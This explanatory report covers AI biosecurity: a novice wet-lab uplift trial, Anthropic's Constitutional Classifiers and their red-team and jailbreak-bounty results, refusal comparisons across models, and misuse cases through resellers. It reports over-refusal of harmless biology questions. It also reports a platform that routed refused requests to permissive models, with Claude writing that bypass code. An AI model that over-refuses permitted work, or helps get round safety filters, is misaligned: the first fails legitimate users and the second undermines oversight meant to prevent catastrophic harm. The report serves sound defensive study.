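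The trial's results only partly fit what MacKenzie and Spinardi might have expected, which is that models supply knowledge but novices still fail because they lack tacit skill. Growing cells is a classic example of a skill that people learn from a teacher, since it depends on sterile habits and an eye for healthy cells. Yet more than half of the participants without models learned it with no teacher, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models gave no measurable help with DNA assembly, even though much of its difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces and materials before the lab work starts.

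Bad advice from the models may help explain this result. In the transcripts, the models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials, and such mistakes can set a novice back a week in a laboratory. Participants with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to send in a correct one. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, concluded that frequent bad advice was a barrier alongside the lack of tacit knowledge.

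Participants who used the chatbots more did not get better results in growing cells. Some barely used them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells or an unfamiliar machine is an obvious thing to ask about. Over the eight weeks, the people with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

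### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known outside the team, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who do this kind of work themselves, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners, though 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

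The institute also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together.

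That is a small change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose only to 0.7%. They evidently regarded a novice's laboratory skill as only one part of the danger. A successful attacker would also need the intention, the materials and a way to cause harm, and an accident could happen without a novice being involved.

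### Whether the result is out of date

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and companies released four new leading models while it was still running. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The 2025 result therefore remains the best direct evidence, but it does not measure what current models can do.

There are good reasons to expect novices with chatbots to do better today. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the trial's tasks, including which DNA pieces to choose and which method to use to join them, where the 2025 models made mistakes. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better advice should help novices considerably. Novices may also have become better at using chatbots.

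Other evidence suggests that models' laboratory skills are limited. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave leading models the records of 20 real laboratory projects, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for the right decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. These were research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, which are harder than following an established method. The company that made the test also ran each model only once per task. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. Both tests measure the model alone, and the 2025 trial gives reason not to infer from such scores what a novice would achieve.

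After learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because their earlier predictions had been too high and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wants new trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He argues that regular trials could check whether the quicker written tests still give meaningful results, and that companies should build safeguards without waiting for a trial to find large uplift. Twice-yearly trials suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, which developers cannot recall after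 a bad result.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Another criticism is that the trial recruited the wrong people. Someone trained in biology knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and can already do the manual work, so a better model should help that person first. By the time a complete beginner can finish a virology workflow with a chatbot, people with partial training may have had useful help for years, in which case a policy triggered only by novice uplift would come late.

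Two past cases give some support to this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But the army researcher already had the skills and the material, so a chatbot could have added little. Aum's trained members, who failed with their biological weapons, are closer to the people who should worry us, those with some ability who are stuck at particular points. The person Anthropic found using its model through a reseller to draft a poxvirus grant application was probably not a beginner either.

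One reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, a country of 300 million would contain 300 of them, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. A biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Biologists may well have that large an advantage on a task that almost every novice fails, but they would lose it if models made novices even moderately competent.

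None of the three studies can settle this. In the laboratory trial, participants with more biology experience did not benefit detectably more from models when growing cells, but nearly all the participants were near the beginner end of the scale. The computer study gave models only to novices and compared their results with those of experts, so it did not measure how much a model helps an expert.

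Expert uplift is difficult to measure because experts differ so much from one another. One solution is to have each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, and compare each person only with themselves. Half of the experts would start with the model. Righetti would start piloting studies of expert uplift now, though he expects them to be much harder to run than the novice trial. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Asking experts to attempt something new and dangerous could also create the knowledge the study was meant to help contain.

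## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering what a hosted model reads and writes

The chatbots in the 2025 laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers. Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to screen both requests and answers on the public versions of its stronger Claude models. It has described two generations of them, in 2025 and 2026, and its published results show roughly what they block and what their drawbacks are. Anthropic ran most of the tests behind these results itself, though outsiders carried out many of the attacks.

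### Why refusal training was not enough

Refusal training teaches a model by example which requests to decline. The examples are finite, but users can phrase a request in any number of ways, and the developer has also trained the model to be as helpful as possible. An input that gets a forbidden answer despite this training is called a jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions. A person trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. A method that works nearly every time is therefore much more useful to them than getting one answer by luck.

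Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, all of which were known to work on a model without refusal training. With refusal training as the only defence, 86% succeeded. The result shows that refusal training gave little protection against somebody who already had a stock of good jailbreaks. It does not measure how often people who asked Claude about chemical weapons got an answer.

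### Building the filter

A separate classifier does only one task, and its developer can retrain it without changing the model it guards. It is hard to find enough training examples, because real dangerous conversations are rare and a company would not want to collect thousands of real weapons recipes from its users. Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model write the examples according to a set of rules.

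These rules are the "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The allowed list is as important as the forbidden one because a classifier trained only on forbidden material could learn to block harmless chemistry too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

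A model without refusal training then writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a topic even when the wording is unusual. The researchers also add many harmless requests written by contractors. When a new kind of attack or a new concern appears, they can change the rules and regenerate the examples.

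The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned on this material. The input classifier reads the request before the model answers and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

The output classifier has a harder task because chatbots show users their answers while they are still being written. If it waited for the end, the user would already have read the dangerous part. It therefore makes a new estimate after every token, which is a word or part of a word:

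p(t) = probability that the whole answer is harmful, given the first t tokens

The system cuts off the answer as soon as p(t) rises above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that stopped the most attacks while keeping false alarms on ordinary conversations below fixed limits.

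The output classifier has to judge every partial answer, but each training example has one label for the whole answer, and many dangerous answers start with a harmless paragraph. The researchers first trained the classifier to predict the label separately at each token, then gradually moved to using the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, since one high estimate ends the answer and later tokens can't reverse the decision.

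### The 2025 record

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

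However, the prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses that much ought to be hard to bypass, and no company could sell a product that used it.

An improved version was practical enough to use. In the automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed for Claude's answers by 23.7%.

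The 3,000 hours of human testing often quoted next to these figures were spent attacking the earlier prototype, not the improved version. The improved version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method for all four kinds of weapon, false alarms came to about 1.74% of traffic. False alarms were also more common for chemistry questions than for traffic overall.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions, whom Anthropic counted as serious participants, spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

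Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated the accounts that kept setting them off and fixed the weakness. But a real attacker isn't limited to a week and would have no reason to report a successful method.

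Sharma and colleagues offer a rough calculation of how much a leaky filter could still help. The best participant in the prototype test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. The chance of getting one at all of ten steps would then be

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

and it falls further with every added step. But this treats the steps as independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who has found a way past the filter at one step will use it again at the next, and with a universal jailbreak the chance at each step is close to 100%. The calculation therefore shows why an imperfect filter can be valuable, but it depends on nobody finding a universal jailbreak.

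### The 2026 version

Anthropic's testers later found two kinds of attack that the first system handled badly. Its input classifier checked only the request and its output classifier only the answer, but an answer can look harmless on its own and be obviously dangerous when read with the request that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then continuously checks the answer against it as the model writes.

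The designs were compared by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the design with separate classifiers and two in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

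The remedy was to run the compute-heavy classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A detector that needs much less compute screens all traffic and passes doubtful exchanges to that classifier. The detector can be oversensitive because flagging an exchange only triggers a second check, and the user notices nothing if that check finds the exchange harmless. The first detector was a small language model, which passed on about 10% of traffic.

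In the final version, they replaced that small model with a probe, which costs almost nothing. To produce each token, Claude computes a great many intermediate numbers, known as activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude already computes a, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version would take about 8 billion,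 or about 21,000 times as many.

A single odd word can raise a probe's estimate of harm, so the researchers average the estimate over neighbouring tokens. In training, they also give the most weight to the tokens where this estimate is highest. Otherwise the probe would learn to flag harmless opening paragraphs because some answers that start that way turn dangerous later.

The probe did almost as well as a full classifier on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores caught more attacks than either did alone. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. For suspicious ones, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

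Anthropic ran this system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, recording what it would have blocked. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. In a separate test, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

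Finding one vulnerability in the final system is weak evidence for ranking the designs. If that system were exactly as weak as the old pair of classifiers, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about one time in nine. The evidence is even weaker for a difference between the final system and the two-stage version without a probe, in which testers had found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. Both comparisons treat the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one tester may make thousands of similar attempts.

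According to a footnote in the paper, no one in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the version without the probe, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that these two bodies, which test AI for the US and UK governments, also found several weaknesses both before and after the classifiers went into service, and that Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. The evidence suggests that finding a universal jailbreak now takes substantial effort, but not that none exists.

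### "40 times cheaper" and "about 1%"

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as about 40 times cheaper, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost at roughly 1%. The two figures use different baselines. Cunningham and colleagues' paper compares the cost of four designs on a scale where the pair of separate classifiers is 100.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
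|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The figure of 40 comes from comparing the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). Compared with the pair of separate classifiers, the final system reduces compute by a factor of about 29.

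The figure of 1% is a share of the cost of running Claude itself. The 2025 system added 23.7% to that cost. If the pair of classifiers in the table costs about the same, the final system adds

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

which is close enough to "roughly 1%". This is only a check that the figures are compatible. The pair in the table has the same layout as the 2025 system but uses different underlying models, and the percentage depends on how expensive the guarded model is. Anthropic gives its figure for Claude Opus 4, a large model.

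The claimed fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The big gain of 2026 was a reduction in compute. A company is much more likely to leave a filter running on all its traffic if the filter adds almost no compute.

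### Five thousand harmless requests for ten dangerous ones

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% is probably much higher than the share of requests that are dangerous. In an illustrative case, a provider receives 10 million requests, 10 of them dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. The 0.05% is borrowed from Anthropic's measured refusal rate, but nobody has published the share of dangerous requests or the catch rate for real traffic.

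- Dangerous requests blocked: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of blocked requests that are dangerous: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%

So the filter blocks about 5,000 harmless requests and about 10 dangerous ones, which means only about one blocked request in 500 is dangerous. Catching every dangerous request would hardly change this ratio, because the filter would stop 10 instead of 9.9. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would leave 500 harmless requests blocked, and about one blocked request in 50 would be dangerous.

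Blocking 5,000 requests out of 10 million may well be justified if it stops 10 that could contribute to mass casualties. But if the provider closed the account behind every blocked request, nearly all the people it shut out would be innocent. A block therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence of guilt. Before the provider acts against anyone, it needs a further check, such as a stronger classifier, a review of the user's other conversations or a human investigation.

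False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since a request for a recipe will rarely set off a weapons filter. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of the 10 million requests concern biology and that all the false alarms occur among them. The filter would then wrongly block 5% of biology requests, a hundred times its average rate. It would block virologists far more often than students of general biology.

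Anthropic set the filter very cautiously when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, because it had found in tests that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. At launch, Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, a switch it calls a fallback. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

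In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, with most of the benefit going to everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic still restricted dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Because the classifier follows written rules, Anthropic could change what the classifier restricts without training a new Claude. The drop in fallbacks suggests that the company considered most of the earlier ones unnecessary.

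### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic could write its own rules for chemistry because its staff can read the chemical literature and decide what to forbid. Nuclear weapons are harder because many of the important details are classified. An employee without access to those details can't know whether a model's answer is correct or contains a secret. The Swiss prosecutors in the Tinner case had a similar problem and called in IAEA experts to examine the files. A government couldn't give a company a complete list of nuclear secrets to block without revealing them to the company.

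In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's security classification allowed the NNSA to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier.

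Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA could not reveal everything it knew and Anthropic did not want to give a government agency its users' conversations. They tested it on artificial conversations instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the agency checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

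The test produced no false alarms, but it included too few harmless conversations to rule out a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. The three percentages fit together only if about 80 of the 300 test conversations were harmless. Anthropic did see false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

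The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know the classifier was running. But testers' prompts tend to be clearer than real ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard for a provider to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

The arrangement settled who decides what is dangerous, at least for nuclear knowledge in the United States. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could set up similar arrangements with the NNSA, though doing so would be voluntary.

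### How developers differ

Developers have no shared definition of dangerous biology, and their models refuse very different things. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers for SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three sets:

- 249 questions about the most dangerous knowledge, which a model should refuse to answer for almost everyone;
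- 149 about dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the general public but could answer for verified scientists;
- 144 about harmless biology, including safe questions close to dangerous subjects, which a model should always answer.

The researchers put each question to each model ten times and recorded whether the model gave the substance of the requested information. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted sets. The researchers retested four models on 2 July, a few weeks after the first test.

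| Model and developer | Restricted questions refused, first test | Restricted questions refused, 2 July | Harmless questions answered, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | not retested | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45.5% | 73.5% | about 98–100% |
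| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 5.6% | not retested | about 98–100% |

Anthropic's models are the strictest, and they also refuse harmless questions most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of them. This is consistent with a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, because few ordinary users ask about biology and the BioTIER set deliberately includes questions near the boundary. Most of Claude's mistaken refusals were near that boundary. Anthropic's models also refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which mainly refused practical ones.

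A strict model doesn't have to refuse so many harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many restricted questions as Sonnet 4.6 and answered at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted questions rose 28 points between the two tests, after Google apparently added a filter outside the model, and its results on harmless questions barely changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar result for Beam, which refused 64.6% of the restricted questions and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. These cases suggest that many developers could make their models refuse considerably more restricted questions before seriously inconveniencing biologists.

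A score also describes a service only on the day it was tested, because developers adjust their filters without releasing a new model. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became considerably more permissive in the few weeks between the tests. Even the four strictest models shared a weakness in one subject, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. It accounted for more than 40% of the restricted questions that each of the four answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question about it.

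BioTIER measures only whether a model will answer a direct question. It does not check whether the answers are correct, and it does not test jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English. A model that refuses 96% of direct questions might do much worse against a determined attacker, and a model that answers everything might give wrong answers.

The range of scores still limits what any single filter can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, so a person whom Claude refuses can ask another model. How much that matters depends on whether the more permissive model is capable enough to be useful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best open-weight models, whose users can remove any filter, only about four months behind the best hosted ones. A strict filter on a leading model is therefore most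 useful in the months after its release, before a comparable model is available without a filter.

### What a filter cannot see

Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude without the classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that someone dangerous could probably have been hired.

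Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing explained all but 62 of the rest. That is reassuring, within the limits of a search by a model. But the gap lasted eleven months, and during that time Anthropic's published tests gave good reason to think the classifiers worked well. Such tests don't show where a company has forgotten to run a classifier.

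A more basic limit is that the text often doesn't show the user's intent. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker ask for the same method in the same words, even a perfect classifier has to treat them alike. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned several working scientists whose use of Claude it thought could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as unable to "assert that they intended harm", even after its investigators had examined the cases. A classifier can hardly do better with one conversation and a fraction of a second. Anthropic does let some vetted users reach models without these filters, but it has to base that decision on who they are, and Marshall and colleagues warn that verifying someone's identity does not verify their intent.

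Dangerous projects can also consist mostly of ordinary questions. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon. He sees the danger in specialised help with one small step after another. Each request may be one that a good filter should allow, such as a question about analysing data or fixing a failed experiment. A filter strict enough to block all such requests would also block much legitimate work in biology.

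The exchange classifier evaluates each answer in the context of its conversation, but a user's project may span months and many conversations. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers after the fact to detect jailbreaks that the real-time filters missed, and the summarising tool in the nuclear project could analyse several flagged conversations together. Both can find patterns that no single exchange contains. Both require the provider to tell which conversations belong to the same person, which it can't do if the person uses several accounts or asks another company's model some of the questions.

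## Restricted researchers who reached Claude through resellers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries and blocks requests from them, but the blocks only work if the company can tell where its users are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists got around the blocks and used Claude for work that the company thought could support biological weapons development. At least two involved resellers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

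### A blocked application and the platform behind it

In May 2026 Claude's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. It can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the scientists as civilians, yet they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found this worrying enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

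The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised its customers' location and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of the messages. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals bothered these customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

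Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no records.

The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. They wrote a test that failed if Claude received a question it would refuse. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the job as reducing over-refusal. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

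### Bird flu on the weaker models

Anthropic discovered the second case in the same month. A researcher with a credible institutional background had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a highly dangerous bird-flu virus adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Research on adaptation could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain, or lead to a laboratory accident. Claude helped the researcher search the literature, plan studies, analyse data and write up the work.

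All the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block work on making such viruses more dangerous. This may well be right, but Anthropic doesn't say that the researcher tried a stronger model and failed, so price or habit could also explain the choice. Anthropic also estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help, but it had no way to compare the researcher's progress with what the same person would have achieved without Claude.

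Anthropic also treats the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes that develop the skills and materials for making such viruses. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one research plan, which the company itself says is at a very early stage. Its evidence of physical work was that the labels on some genetic data were consistent with the group having virus samples.

### A poxvirus application in an hour

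The third scientist, a customer of a reseller relay, got much more from Claude in far less time. The scientist used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that had high-containment facilities and planned to work with live viruses. Claude drafted the whole document in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and what to do if something went wrong.

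The classifiers did not block this, because the research was dual use and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus. The contrast with the bird-flu case therefore comes largely from each project's stated purpose. The poxvirus applicant could use a stronger model because the text of the request was permitted.

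The hour measures how fast Claude writes, not whether the application was good, whether anyone funded it or how long the laboratory's own staff would have needed. A laboratory equipped to handle live poxviruses presumably has people who can write a grant application, so Claude may mainly have saved them time.

### Two toxin projects outside the classifier's scope

In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, and then to build software that designed improved versions of them. The stated goal was medical, mainly new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also covered molecules that can paralyse, and some of the toxins were related to ones under export control. The work was part of a state-supported programme, and Anthropic cites international assessments that had already raised concerns about this class of toxins in that location.

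The fifth researcher used a computer to redesign various toxins for a national research programme. The work also covered a protein from a virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague. This is strange in a progress report, though a scientist might do it to protect unpublished results.

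The classifier hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and new molecules with possible medical uses fall outside that purpose. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional policy, and it doesn't cite any rule that the same research would have broken in a permitted country.

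### What a relay does to the provider's knowledge

An account normally comes with a payment method, a location and a history of conversations, which let a provider connect one user's questions over time. When someone uses a reseller's relay, the provider sees the relay's payment details and location, and only the relay's operator, if anyone, knows who is asking the questions. The relay behind the poxvirus application exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. If the provider treats a relay's account as one user, it may combine one customer's virology questions with another's chemistry questions and infer a threatening project that doesn't exist. It may also miss a real project if the relay spreads one customer's questions over several accounts.

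Zero data retention makes this worse, since investigators have no past messages to examine. An automatic fallback also removes the warning that blocked requests provide. Anthropic found the chikungunya platform because its classifier blocked a request. Once the platform sends such requests to other models first, Claude receives mostly harmless ones and the classifier has little to flag. Anthropic could then see fewer blocked requests even though the users' research had not changed.

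### Why the bans lasted only days

After a ban closes an account, the operator still has its software, its customers and the knowledge of how to open another. The reseller networks also have customers outside biology, including companies that train rival models on Claude's answers, so losing a few virologists is unlikely to put them out of business.

How much a ban achieves depends on two delays. If the provider needs D days to find an account and the operator needs R days to replace it, then

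share of time with access = D ÷ (D + R).

Suppose the provider takes 30 days to find the account and the operator takes three days to replace it. The operator then has access for 30 ÷ 33, or about 91% of the time. Finding accounts twice as fast lowers this only to about 83%. If detection still took 30 days but the provider made replacing an account take 30 days too, the share would fall to 50%. These numbers are invented, and an operator with several accounts open at once would have access more of the time. Still, quick detection alone may not reduce access much when new accounts are easy to get.

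Bans can still be useful. They make the operator spend money and effort, and Anthropic learned more about the chikungunya platform's operation from what the platform did after its ban. A company can also warn other companies about the accounts it finds, which matters when a platform sends refused questions to a competitor.

### From the question to the person asking it

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard for expert biology. It argues that the text often doesn't reveal intent, so a classifier that blocked the poxvirus and toxin projects would also block much medical research. Classifiers can still guard a narrow set of the most dangerous subjects. For everything else, Anthropic wants to know who the user is and which institution is behind them, and to keep enough records to notice misuse. It calls trusted access programmes the only safe way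 to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

The cases support the first half of this argument well. The poxvirus application could have served either purpose, and no rewording of the classifier's rules would change that. The second half depends on identity revealing something about intent that the text doesn't, and the evidence for that is weaker. The bird-flu researcher had a credible institution, and the poxvirus applicant's laboratory had the right facilities. Either laboratory would probably look like a good candidate for trusted access if it were in a friendly country, since they were suspicious mostly because of the state behind them.

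Anthropic itself gives a reason why checking individuals may not be enough. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in that position could pass a check while answering every question honestly.

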